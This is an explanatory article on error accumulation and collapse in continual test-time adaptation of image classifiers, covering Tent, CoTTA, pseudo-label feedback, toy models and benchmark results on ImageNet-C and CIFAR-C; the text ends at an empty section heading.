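# Error accumulation and collapse in continual test-time adaptation

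## What is continual test-time adaptation, and what counts as collapse?

Continual test-time adaptation is a set of machine-learning techniques that let a trained model keep updating itself after deployment, using unlabelled data, as conditions change. For example, a classifier might sort the vehicles passing under a road camera into cars, buses and trucks. Its engineers trained it on labelled photographs, most of them sharp and taken in daylight. Then fog sets in, dust settles on the lens, and the sensor gets noisier with age. The categories stay the same, but the images no longer resemble the training photographs, so the classifier makes more mistakes. Labelling new images takes too long for a system already in use, and the training photographs may be unavailable because of privacy or bandwidth limits. The classifier then has to be adapted using only the trained model and the incoming images.

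Test-time adaptation has no labels, so the model has to learn from its own predictions, and some of those are wrong. An update based on a wrong prediction can make further wrong predictions more likely. Over thousands of updates, the model can become less accurate than it would have been without adaptation. Researchers call this collapse, although they do not all use the word in the same way.

The *source model* is the trained model before any adaptation, and θ0 stands for its weights. The *test stream* is the sequence of unlabelled inputs the model receives after deployment.

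### One cycle of adaptation

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that much of the later work builds on. The name is short for "test entropy", which the method minimizes.

A cycle begins when a batch of images arrives, often 64 of them. The model computes one raw score per class for each image, and the softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities p that add up to one:

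p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose an image gets scores of 2, 1 and 0.1 for car, bus and truck. The probabilities are then 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the system outputs "car". So far, the process is the same as in ordinary use.

Next comes the loss, the number that the update tries to lower. In ordinary training the loss compares the prediction with the right answer. Tent has no right answer to compare with, so it uses the entropy of the prediction:

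H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. With three classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 3 (about 1.10), when each class has a third. The prediction above has an entropy of 0.85. Tent calculates how a small change in each adjustable weight would affect the batch's average entropy, then moves those weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. If this raised the car score from 2 to 3 (a real step is far smaller), the probabilities would become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05, and the entropy would fall to 0.54. The model then repeats the process on the next batch, starting from the changed weights. Because the prediction comes before the update, each batch benefits only from updates made on earlier batches.

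The step lowered the loss whether the vehicle was a car or a bus. If it was a car, the model has improved, but if it was a bus, the step has cut the probability of the right answer from 0.24 to 0.11.

Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct on corrupted images, so minimizing entropy generally pushes predictions towards the right class. They also noted that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to whichever class is already ahead. Tent makes this shortcut harder by adjusting weights that every image in the batch shares, but doesn't rule it out, because a model that outputs "car" with complete certainty for every image has an entropy of zero.

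### Which weights change

Tent leaves more than 99% of the model's parameters alone. It works on the batch normalisation layers, which many image classifiers have between their other layers and which keep the numbers passing through in a steady range. For each channel (one of the features that a layer computes across the image), such a layer turns an input x into

x′ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

The mean μ and the standard deviation σ are *statistics*, which the layer measures from data without using a loss. An unadapted model uses values from its training set, whereas Tent discards those and measures μ and σ on the current test batch. If fog raises all the values in a channel, subtracting the new mean removes much of that rise. The scale γ and the shift β are parameters *learned* by gradient descent during training, and Tent keeps adjusting them to lower the entropy.

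In Tent, the layer recomputes its statistics for each batch but carries its scale and shift over to the next, so harmful changes can accumulate in the scale and shift.

### Pseudo-labels and averaged teachers

Tent belongs to a wider group of methods that learn from pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used as if they were true labels. A pseudo-label can be hard (car) or soft (0.66 car, 0.24 bus, 0.10 truck). Training lowers the cross-entropy −Σ_c q_c log p_c between the pseudo-label q and the prediction p. If q equals p, this formula becomes the entropy of p. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats Tent as a method that uses its own prediction as the pseudo-label.

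The pseudo-label can also come from a second copy of the model. CoTTA, the method that the same paper proposes, gets its pseudo-labels from an *averaged teacher*. The teacher starts with the source weights θ0. After every update of the adapting copy, known as the student, the teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

θ′ ← α θ′ + (1 − α) θ

The factor α is commonly 0.999 (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*). At that value, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way toward the student at each step. One bad update therefore barely changes the teacher, but a long run of bad updates in the same direction can change it substantially.

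### From one fixed shift to a changing stream

The standard test images come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, uses algorithms to corrupt the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. There are 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital distortions, such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Most have everyday causes, such as low light for Gaussian noise, fast camera movement for motion blur and ice crystals on the lens for frost. Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 versions of the image set. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gets about 76% of the clean images right, but only 18% at the highest severity.

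In early studies, researchers adapted the model to each of the 75 versions separately. They recorded its error on one version, then restored the source weights before starting the next. Under this procedure, Tent reached an average error of 44.0%, against 49.9% for re-measuring the batch statistics alone and 50.2% for the best robustness training of the time. These were good results, but a model in a roadside camera is not reset to its source weights each time the weather changes.

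In the CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues ran the 15 corruptions one after another at the highest severity, without restoring the source weights between them or signalling when the corruption changed. One test used CIFAR-100-C, a smaller benchmark with 100 classes and 10,000 images per corruption. Tent's error there began at 37% on Gaussian noise, against 73% for the source model. From the sixth corruption onwards, Tent did worse than the source model on every one, and by the fifteenth its error was 90%, against 41% for the source model. Tent degraded much less on the ten-class CIFAR-10-C. Its average error was 20.7% without restarts and 18.6% when the researchers restored the source weights at each new corruption, both far below the source model's 43.5%. Carrying the weights over increased Tent's error in both tests, but the increase outweighed the gain from adaptation only on the harder CIFAR-100-C.

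*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) shows which part of Tent does the harm. It tests models on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another, at the highest severity and in ten different orders. The unadapted model averaged 18.0% accuracy. Re-measuring only the batch statistics raised this to 31.5%. Tent, which also updates the scale and shift, averaged 15.6%, so the learned updates more than cancelled the gain from re-measuring the statistics.

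The changing stream is now the normal setting. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), defines it as adaptation without labels, source data, or any notice of when one kind of shift gives way to another. The model processes each batch once. The survey names two risks, error accumulation from noisy pseudo-labels and forgetting what the source model learned. Its definition also says that the weights evolve without any reset. Read strictly, that would exclude the main proposal of Press and colleagues, which is to restore the source weights at regular intervals, but researchers still compare their own methods with it as a competitor.

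### Two definitions of collapse

Press and colleagues say that a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the pretrained model without adaptation. This definition is practical because it shows whether adaptation was worth doing, and anyone with a labelled benchmark can check it by running the pretrained model on the same stream.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, define collapse by the classes that the model predicts. Write Y_t for the true class at step t and Ŷ_t for the predicted one. A model collapses from step τ if there is some set of classes S that does occur in the data, so that Pr(Y_t ∈ S) > 0, while the probability of predicting any class in S goes to zero:

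Pr(Ŷ_t ∈ S) → 0 as t → τ

In one experiment, they ran RoTTA, an adaptation method with an averaged teacher, through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions 20 times in a row, on a stream in which images of the same class arrived close together. Its error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the last. By then the model was labelling almost every animal "deer" and using "airplane" for vehicles. Its error was also well above the source model's 43.5%, so RoTTA had collapsed in both senses.

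A model can meet the first definition without any class disappearing from its predictions. In the road camera example, a foggy morning might bring 100 cars, 100 buses and 100 trucks, of which the source model gets 70 of each right. After a long period of adaptation, the model might get only 50 of each right, with the 50 mistakes in each class split evenly between the other two. Accuracy has dropped from 70% to 50%, so the model has collapsed by the first definition. But it still outputs "car" 100 times (50 correctly, 25 for buses and 25 for trucks), and the same goes for "bus" and "truck", so no class has vanished or even become rarer.

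The published results contain a similar ambiguity. On the same repeated stream, two other methods, RMT and ROID, had average errors of 75.8% and 72.7%. Both were far worse than the source model from the first pass on, so they had collapsed by the first definition. But Hoang and colleagues describe them as stable because their error did not climb from one pass to the next. With ten equally common classes, an error of around 75% is not enough to tell whether any class has disappeared from the predictions.

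The reverse can also happen, at least on paper. Say the morning's 300 vehicles include only 10 trucks, and the source model is right half the time. An adapted model that never outputs "truck" but gets 90% of the cars and buses right has an accuracy of 87%, much better than the source model, even though it has lost a class. So neither definition implies the other, though losing classes is usually the more serious failure. Hoang and colleagues regard it as irreversible unless the model is reset to θ0. This makes sense with hard pseudo-labels, because a class that the model never predicts supplies no examples from which to relearn it.

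Researchers currently use *collapse* in two senses. Sójka and colleagues use it to mean accuracy below the source model's. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use it to mean that a model predicts only a few classes for all inputs. Kang and Guo (2026) use it the same way in *CAMA*. They study models that match images with text, and look for collapse in the average prediction of a batch, where a few classes come to take up most of the probability. From here on, *collapse* refers to the first sense and *class collapse* to the second.

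### "Model collapse" in generative models

A third meaning of "collapse" is better known outside this field. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use "model collapse" for a process in which each generation of a generative model, such as a language model, trains on data produced by the previous one. The models first lose the rare cases. Later, their output has little resemblance to the original data and much less variety. In a simple mathematical version, each model is a bell curve fitted to a sample drawn from the previous curve, with the sample size held constant. As this repeats, the width of the curve shrinks to zero with probability one.

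Collapse in test-time adaptation resembles the model collapse described by Shumailov and colleagues, since in both cases errors feed back into training. But in test-time adaptation the images remain real photographs, and only the labels come from the model. A single model also changes over minutes or days, and it is adapted because conditions change, whereas Shumailov and colleagues find model collapse even when the underlying data never shift.

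Researchers who study generative models also disagree about what "collapse" means. *Position* (2025) argues that the same results can count as collapse for one researcher and not for another, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reports at least eight definitions in use. The claim that collapse is inevitable does not hold in general. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model trained entirely on another model's output can avoid collapse, provided the other model learns only from stable sources. Papers on test-time adaptation sometimes cite the 2024 work for the term, as Lim and colleagues do, but its proofs are about generating data and refitting models to it, and do not apply to a classifier that adapts to fog.

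## How do wrong pseudo-labels multiply?

If a model mistakes a bus in fog for a car and then trains on that answer, it becomes slightly more likely to call the next one a car. Researchers call this *confirmation bias*, and they had seen it in ordinary training some years before anyone tried to adapt models continually after deployment.

### Confirmation bias

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The model can produce its own targets for the unlabelled images and then learn from them, but some of these targets are wrong. If they carry too much weight in training, the penalty for disagreeing with them outweighs the penalty for misclassifying the labelled images, and the model stops learning anything new. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) calls this problem "confirmation bias" and proposes getting better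 targets from an averaged teacher, a method CoTTA later used.

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define confirmation bias more narrowly, as overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels. To measure it, they took the images the model got wrong on each pass through CIFAR-10 and calculated how far its probabilities were from an even spread over the classes. With plain pseudo-labelling, the model became much surer of its wrong answers as training went on.

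True labels, which are unavailable in test-time adaptation, helped to correct this. With 500 labelled images and batches of 100, a batch held about one labelled image, and the validation error was 52.4%. Putting at least 16 labelled images in every batch cut it to 35.1%. Arazo and colleagues also tried mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup alone gave an error of 32.1%, and adding the 16-image minimum cut it to 13.7%. With 4,000 labelled images, the minimum made little difference to plain pseudo-labelling (11.4% error without it, 10.9% with it).

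### How online updating closes the loop

In continual test-time adaptation, the model sees each image once, so a wrong pseudo-label does lasting damage by affecting the model's predictions on later images. A semi-supervised model sees the same images hundreds of times, so it can also memorise a wrong label for a particular image.

In the previous section's example, the model gave probabilities of 0.66 for car, 0.24 for bus and 0.10 for truck. If the vehicle is actually a bus, the hard pseudo-label "car" is wrong, and the cross-entropy loss pushes each score in proportion to the label minus the prediction: +0.34 for car, −0.24 for bus and −0.10 for truck. The true label would have pushed bus up by 0.76 and car down by 0.66. Because all images share the same weights, the update also changes the scores of other images, and it tends to affect similar ones most, such as other buses in fog. A bus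 that the model barely recognised before may now be classified as a car, so it also gets the wrong pseudo-label and its update pushes the scores in the same direction.

Training on buses that the model still recognises counteracts the error, so one mistake need not start a runaway process. But each additional bus that the model mislabels weakens this correction and reinforces the error.

The model can also become more confident in all its predictions, right and wrong, without changing any of them. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear classifiers. Such a classifier already agrees with its own hard labels, so if nothing limits the size of its weights, it can minimise the loss by scaling them up. Entropy losses such as Tent's have a related weakness. According to *CLIPTTA* (2025), which studies models that match images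 with text, Tent keeps reinforcing the dominant classes even as the imbalance grows.

The clearest evidence that the feedback loop causes the harm comes from language models trained on their own generated text. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) reports that more than 98% of the damage disappeared when a frozen copy of the model generated the text instead, so that updates could no longer affect later training data.

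### A two-cluster model of collapse

Hoang and colleagues studied the loop in a classifier simple enough to analyse by hand. Its inputs are single numbers. A fraction p₀ of them belong to class 0 and follow a bell curve with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The rest, p₁ = 1 − p₀, belong to class 1 and follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁². These proportions are fixed. The classifier keeps an estimate of each curve, with means μ̂₀ and μ̂₁, and assigns an input to the class whose estimated curve is higher at that point. Its estimates start at the true values.

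After each prediction Ŷ_t, the classifier updates the mean of the class it predicted and leaves the other alone:

μ̂_{y,t} = (1 − α) μ̂_{y,t−1} + α E[X_t | Ŷ_t = y]  if Ŷ_t = y

μ̂_{y,t} = μ̂_{y,t−1}  otherwise

The variances follow the same rule. It is the same moving average used for a teacher model, except that α is now the weight on the new data, whereas in CoTTA's formula it was the weight on the old average.

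The mistakes come from outside. Hoang and colleagues flip some correct "1" labels to "0" and never flip any the other way, as a stand-in for the effect of severe shifts or of batches with few classes. They describe the result by an error rate

ε_t = Pr(Y_t = 1 | Ŷ_t = 0)

ε_t is the share of predicted negatives that are actually positive. If 100 inputs get the label 0 and 10 of them belong to class 1, ε_t is 0.1, however many positives there are in total. The paper calls ε_t the false negative rate, but that term usually means the share of actual positives that a classifier misses.

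**Lemma 1** states when the classifier stops predicting class 1:

Pr(Ŷ_t = 1) → 0 if and only if ε_t → p₁

Because pseudo-labels flip only from 1 to 0, every class-0 input gets the pseudo-label 0, so Pr(Ŷ_t = 0) = p₀ / (1 − ε_t). If the classes are equally common, 56% of predictions are 0 when the error rate ε_t is 0.1, and all of them are 0 when it is 0.5.

**Lemma 2** describes what is left after that. The estimated curve for class 0 approaches

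N(p₀μ₀ + p₁μ₁, p₀σ₀² + p₁σ₁² + p₀p₁(μ₀ − μ₁)²)

which has the mean and variance of all the data taken together. One cluster now covers both classes. (The proof treats the combined data as a single bell curve. A mixture of two bell curves is generally not one, so only the mean and variance match.)

**Theorem 1** follows the drift towards that state. Let d_t = |E[μ̂_{0,t}] − μ₁| be the distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1. Then

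d_t − d_{t−1} ≤ α p₀ ( |μ₀ − μ₁| − d_{t−1} / (1 − ε_t) )

If the bracket is negative, the estimate for class 0 moves closer to class 1. Correctly labelled inputs pull it back towards μ₀, and mislabelled ones pull it towards μ₁.

**Corollary 1** gives a condition for collapse. For a long enough run of steps,

p₁ ≥ ε_t > 1 − d_{t−1} / |μ₀ − μ₁|

The right-hand side is the fraction of the distance to μ₁ that the estimate has already moved. This fraction starts at zero, so any error moves the estimate. As the fraction grows, moving the estimate further requires a higher error rate.

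In their simulation, the means are 0 and 2, the classes are equally common and α is 0.05. With a constant error rate of 0.1, the first step changes the distance by 0.025 × (2 − 2/0.9), or about −0.006. The movement then slows, and it stops when the bracket reaches zero, at a distance of 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8. The same arithmetic for other constant error rates gives:

| Error rate ε | Share of predictions that are "0" | Final distance to μ₁ | Final estimate of μ₀ |
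|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last row is the merged cluster of Lemma 2, while the second row shows only a limited bias. If both curves kept their original width, an estimate of 0.2 would move the boundary between the classes from 1 to 1.1 and raise the overall error from 15.9% to 16.0%. The update rate α affects how quickly the estimate reaches these end points, but not their values.

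In this model, the classifier collapses only if the error rate keeps rising until it reaches p₁, so a constant, moderate error rate doesn't cause collapse. This means the condition in Corollary 1 isn't sufficient. With a constant error rate of 0.1, the estimate never quite moves a tenth of the way, so the condition holds at every step, but the classifier never collapses. Hoang and colleagues add that the error rate must tend to p₁, but by Lemma 1 that is equivalent to collapse.

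### Does the error rate have to rise?

The theorem takes the error rate as given, so it shows what a rising rate would do but not whether the rate would rise by itself. The simulation, which tests this more directly, fed the classifier 6,000 inputs in batches of 10 and flipped 10% of the correct positive labels in each batch. Predictions of class 0 became steadily more common, the error rate climbed, and the two estimated curves merged into one with the parameters given by Lemma 2 (here a mean of 1 and a variance of 2). Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate.

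Flipping 10% of the labels of two well-separated classes would by itself keep ε at about 0.09. For ε to reach 0.5, the classifier must also have started labeling the remaining positives as "0". This probably happens through the loop described above, in which flipped labels shift and widen the estimated curve for class 0, so the classifier assigns more of the positives to class 0 without any flipping. The simulation therefore includes the feedback that the theorem leaves out, although it still needed a steady supply of outside errors to start it.

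In this model, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. The run without flips also had many errors, because the two curves overlap and about 16% of inputs fall on the wrong side of the boundary even with the true means and variances. That is nearly four times as many errors as the flips add at the start. They did no lasting harm, probably because they were equally common in both directions, so they didn't push the boundary either way, and because they involved inputs near the boundary. The positives that this classifier misreads have an average value of about 0.5, whereas the theorem assumes that mislabelled positives average 2, and so pull much harder.

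Other theory also shows that learning from imperfect labels can reduce error. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) also deals with two symmetric clusters. It proves that if the first labeller's error is below a certain constant, repeated training on its own labels brings the classifier as close as desired to the best possible one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) finds that on mixtures of bell curves, self-training improves accuracy even when it gets stuck before reaching the best classifier. In both papers, the wrong labels come from the classifier's own boundary, and no labels are flipped in one direction.

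These results assume that the data stay put. Kumar and colleagues allow them to shift gradually from one domain to the next, with the model retraining on its own labels each time. For linear classifiers they prove that

new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

where ρ is the size of the shift, 1/R is the margin that the classifier tries to keep between the data and its boundary, and α* is the best loss achievable on the new domain. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and counts near misses as well as errors. Since the factor in front of the old loss is at least 2, the guarantee weakens quickly as shifts accumulate. This isn't just a loose bound. The researchers construct a case in which the loss doubles with every two shifts, even with unlimited data, so that a classifier starting with a loss of 1% reaches 50% within 14 shifts.

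That is a worst case. The same paper shows that if each class follows a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction and the starting classifier is close to the best possible, gradual self-training ends with the best classifier for the final domain. It also tests a model trained to classify the gender of American high school students from portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. The model was 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised this only to 77%, while working through the intermediate years in order raised it to 84%. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) later proved a much better error bound under looser assumptions.

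So in theory, errors can shrink, settle or multiply, depending on the data and the starting model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds no universal guarantee for test-time adaptation. Experiments on real networks are needed to show whether errors multiply in practice.

### Narrowing predictions in real networks

Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, looked for the same narrowing without injecting any errors. They adapted an image classifier with an averaged teacher on ImageNet-C and tracked the effective number of classes in its pseudo-labels:

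C_eff = exp( −Σ_y p̄(y) log p̄(y) )

Here p̄ is the average prediction over a recent window. C_eff is 1,000 if the model uses all 1,000 classes equally, and 10 if it divides its predictions equally among ten. Even on a balanced stream, C_eff fell slightly, and the error rose gradually late in the run.

The effect was stronger on a skewed stream, in which 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images and a different 50 dominated under each corruption. Some narrowing is appropriate there, because the data are narrower too. The average error was 47.5% with slow updates and 48.3% with medium-speed updates. With fast updates it was 86.8%, and the model collapsed in two of three runs. The fast setting used a learning rate 20 times the slow one and a teacher that followed the student 100 times as closely.

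In the two-cluster model, the update rate affects only how fast the estimate drifts. Here it determined whether the network collapsed, presumably because a model that changes faster makes more mistakes, so the error rate depends on the update rate.

Amar and Lindenbaum then counteracted the narrowing by rescaling the pseudo-labels so that, over the last 1,024 predictions, the model used all classes about equally often. None of the three fast runs collapsed, and the average error was 48.1%. With only three runs, the result is limited, but it suggests that narrow pseudo-labels are part of the cause of collapse as well as a symptom. With slow updates, where nothing was going wrong, the same correction raised the error slightly, to 49.1%.

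### Which classes absorb the others

On the repeated CIFAR-10-C stream, RoTTA merged animals into "deer" and vehicles into "airplane", which suggests that classes don't disappear at random. Hoang and colleagues compared these mergers with the source model's features, the numbers a network computes for an image just before classifying it. Classes whose average features were more similar before adaptation were more likely to merge. We can therefore partly predict which classes are at risk from the source model alone. The merging was not quite complete. RoTTA was still right on about 30% of images in the last pass, while a model that used only two labels for ten equally common classes could be right on at most 20%.

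Hoang and colleagues connect this pattern to the distance |μ₀ − μ₁| in their theorem, arguing that closer clusters are at greater risk. Closeness matters because it produces more errors. When two means are two standard deviations apart, the best classifier gets about 16% of inputs wrong, and when they are four apart it gets about 2% wrong. The theorem by itself doesn't show that closer clusters are at greater risk, because dividing both sides by |μ₀ − μ₁| removes the distance from the inequality. At a given error rate, close and distant clusters therefore move the same fraction of the way in the same number of steps.

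Similarity doesn't explain why "deer" rather than "horse" became the label for animals. In the two-cluster model, class 0 absorbs class 1 because the experimenters flipped labels in that direction. Nobody chooses the direction in a real network, where a small initial imbalance between two similar classes may be enough to determine which one absorbs the other.

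## Why does minimising entropy help at first and then hurt?

The two-cluster model fails only if an outside source keeps flipping labels. Tent has no such source, and every step is meant to lower the same loss, yet its accuracy on ImageNet-scale data usually rises for a while and then falls.

### Different models with the same low entropy

For a single image, the entropy step pushes the score z_c of each class in proportion to

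p_c (z_c − z̄), where z̄ = Σ_j p_j z_j

Here z̄ is the average score, weighted by the probabilities. The vehicle with scores of 2, 1 and 0.1 has an average of 1.57, so the pushes are +0.28 for car, −0.14 for bus and −0.14 for truck. Kang and Guo prove that the leading class always gets the largest upward push. So if the scores of one image could move freely, minimising entropy would never change the predicted class. A wrong prediction can only be corrected through other images, whose updates change the same weights.

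*Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) shows that the push also fades as the model becomes certain, falling to zero as the top probability approaches 1. With three classes and a top probability of 0.99, it is about 0.05. Images with uncertain predictions therefore influence the update most, while those with confident predictions, including most of the correctly classified images, have little influence.

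The loss does not depend on which class gets the highest probability. A classifier that always predicts "car" with complete certainty has zero entropy, and so does one that correctly classifies 100 cars, 100 buses and 100 trucks with complete certainty. The entropy of the *average prediction* is zero for the first classifier and log 3 for the second, but Tent's loss does not include this quantity.

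Another shortcut is to scale up all the scores, which lowers entropy without changing any answers. Doubling every score in the example lowers the entropy from 0.85 to 0.45, and the output is still "car". In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to images with severe artificial snow. The scores grew rapidly, and the score vectors of different images increasingly pointed the same way.

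### Why accuracy rises at first

Entropy is highest for images near a boundary between classes. Lowering it tends to move images away from the boundaries, so the boundaries end up where there are few images. If each class forms its own group, the boundaries then lie between the groups, and accuracy improves.

The benefit of entropy minimisation depends on starting with a reasonably accurate classifier. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) proves, under assumptions about how the data are distributed, that entropy minimisation removes a classifier's reliance on a misleading feature if the source classifier is accurate enough. Without those assumptions, entropy minimisation can increase that reliance. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023) derives a condition under which self-training produces a classifier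 no better than chance on the new data.

Wang and colleagues had a simpler explanation for Tent's success, namely that confident predictions are more often correct, so reinforcing them helps. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma*, using ImageNet-C images with medium Gaussian noise, split into one set for adaptation and another for measuring accuracy. When Tent adapted to the whole first set, accuracy on the second rose by 12.38 percentage points. They then removed every image that the model had classified correctly at the start. These made up 45% of the set and had much lower entropy than average (1.85 against 2.84). Adapting to the rest still raised accuracy by 10.50 points. Even after they removed all images whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.88 points.

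The model improved by training only on images it initially got wrong, so reinforcing correct answers can't be the main reason for the early gain. One possible reason is that wrong answers scattered over hundreds of classes push the model in many directions and partly cancel out, while the tightening of groups of similar images adds up.

### A toy model with two scale parameters

In the appendix to *RDumb*, Press and colleagues use a small classifier to show the whole process. Each input is a point in the plane and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Along one line, the class direction, the classes have means of −1 and +1, each with a variance of 1. Perpendicular to that line, the variance is only 0.03. The classifier is a batch normalisation layer followed by logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the two normalised coordinates and turns it into a probability.

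After training the classifier on clean points, the researchers rotated the data by 20 degrees and added noise, most of it roughly at right angles to the class direction. They rotated the noise by 30 degrees rather than 20 to break the symmetry between noise and signal. The noise had a variance of 0.25 along its short axis and either 4 or 25 along its long one. Tent then ran for 60,000 steps, each on all 300,000 points, and adjusted only the normalisation layer's two scale parameters. The layer needed no shift because the data were centred on zero.

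With a noise variance of 4, accuracy rose and stayed high. With a variance of 25, accuracy also rose at first, but adaptation continued past the high-accuracy region and ended at low entropy and low accuracy. Both runs used the same starting classifier and learning rate.

The classifier's boundary is a straight line through the centre of the data. Changing the ratio of the two scale parameters turns this line, and enlarging both makes all predictions more confident. For a given size of the parameters, a point's entropy depends only on its distance from the line, so Tent turns the line towards a position with few points nearby. A line between the classes has fairly few. But strong noise spreads points far out to both sides, and a line that splits them by their noise can have even fewer points nearby, although the side a point falls on is then unrelated to its class.

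A rough calculation shows the size of the temptation. It leaves out the rotation and the normalisation, and treats the noise as exactly perpendicular to the class direction:

| The boundary splits points by | Points within 0.5 of the boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 24% | 81% |
| Noise with variance 4 | 20% | 50% |
| Noise with variance 25 | 8% | 50% |

Accuracy rises at first because the rotation has left the source boundary at an angle to the classes, and correcting that angle also lowers the entropy. Turning the line away from the classes raises confidence only a little with the weaker noise, but a lot with the stronger noise, where even a small turn adds a lot of noise to the classifier's output. On these rough numbers, the useless boundary has slightly fewer points nearby even when the variance is 4. If that also holds in the full model, the stable run succeeded because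 of where it started, since the useless boundary would have the lower loss.

Unlike the constant classifier described above, the toy model keeps predicting both classes about equally often, because the line always passes through the centre and about half of the points fall on each side. The model therefore fails with low entropy but without class collapse, and counting the predicted classes wouldn't reveal the failure.

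### Weights that grow too late to explain the fall

Once the boundary has settled, increasing the scale parameters still lowers the entropy, so the toy model predicts that the adapted weights will keep growing. Press and colleagues looked for this growth in a ResNet-50 adapted with ETA, an entropy method that selects its samples. They used a stream from Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), their benchmark of smoothly changing image damage. The adapted weights grew in all layers and kept growing long after accuracy had collapsed. In a close-up of the early part of the run, however, the growth was still not visible well after the collapse.

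Large weights therefore can't cause the initial drop in accuracy, and monitoring them would give no useful warning. The researchers conclude that regularising the weights is not enough to avoid collapse. The measurement supports this conclusion for penalties on the *size* of the weights. It is weaker evidence for penalties on their distance from θ0, since weights can move away from their source values without getting larger overall, much as the toy boundary can turn without any increase in confidence.

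*The Entropy Enigma* plays down growing scores as a cause of failure in test-time adaptation because methods usually leave the final layer unchanged. But measurements by Chen and colleagues show that scores can still grow under Tent, presumably because the adapted normalisation layers pass larger features to the final layer.

### How the embeddings move

The toy model has two adjustable numbers, whereas a ResNet-50 has tens of thousands of scale and shift parameters. To see what happens in a ResNet-50, *The Entropy Enigma* tracks embeddings, the features that reach the final layer. The researchers ran Tent for 50,000 steps on each of many corrupted versions of ImageNet from ImageNet-C and two similar collections. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are hard to tell apart, so they restricted this analysis to 16 broader classes, which cover about 20% of the images.

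They sorted the embeddings into 16 clusters with the k-means algorithm and took two measurements. The *Silhouette score* compares an embedding's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so a high score means tight, well-separated clusters. To find the *Shift distance*, they computed the average embedding of each class on clean ImageNet images, paired each cluster with one of these averages so that the total distance was as small as possible, and took the average distance across the pairs.

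The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. While accuracy was rising, larger increases in the Silhouette score correlated with larger accuracy gains (0.70), and the test embeddings stayed close to those of clean images, sometimes moving closer. While it was falling, the test embeddings moved away from those of clean images, and the datasets on which they moved furthest tended to lose the most accuracy (a correlation of −0.79).

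Minimising entropy can help at first and then hurt because Tent doesn't update the final layer, which learned its boundaries from clean training images. Tighter clusters help as long as they line up with those boundaries. Once they drift, even a well-separated cluster can end up on the wrong side of a boundary.

The paper compares entropy minimisation to Expectation-Maximisation, a clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the clusters to fit their points. In a small simulation, clusters that started in the right places stayed correct, while clusters that started slightly off looked good at first and then mixed the classes. In ordinary clustering the points stay fixed, but each Tent update also moves the embeddings, and nothing keeps them near their original positions.

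These are correlations, and the researchers defined the two phases by whether accuracy was rising or falling. They didn't test whether accuracy would hold up if the embeddings were kept in place. Still, the results fit the toy model well. In both cases, adaptation first improves a slightly misplaced solution and then moves it past the good region, because moving further still lowers entropy and nothing in the loss marks where that region is. Both also use data from a single fixed shift, so accuracy can fall even when conditions stay the same, although changing conditions may make the fall worse.

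### When the turn comes

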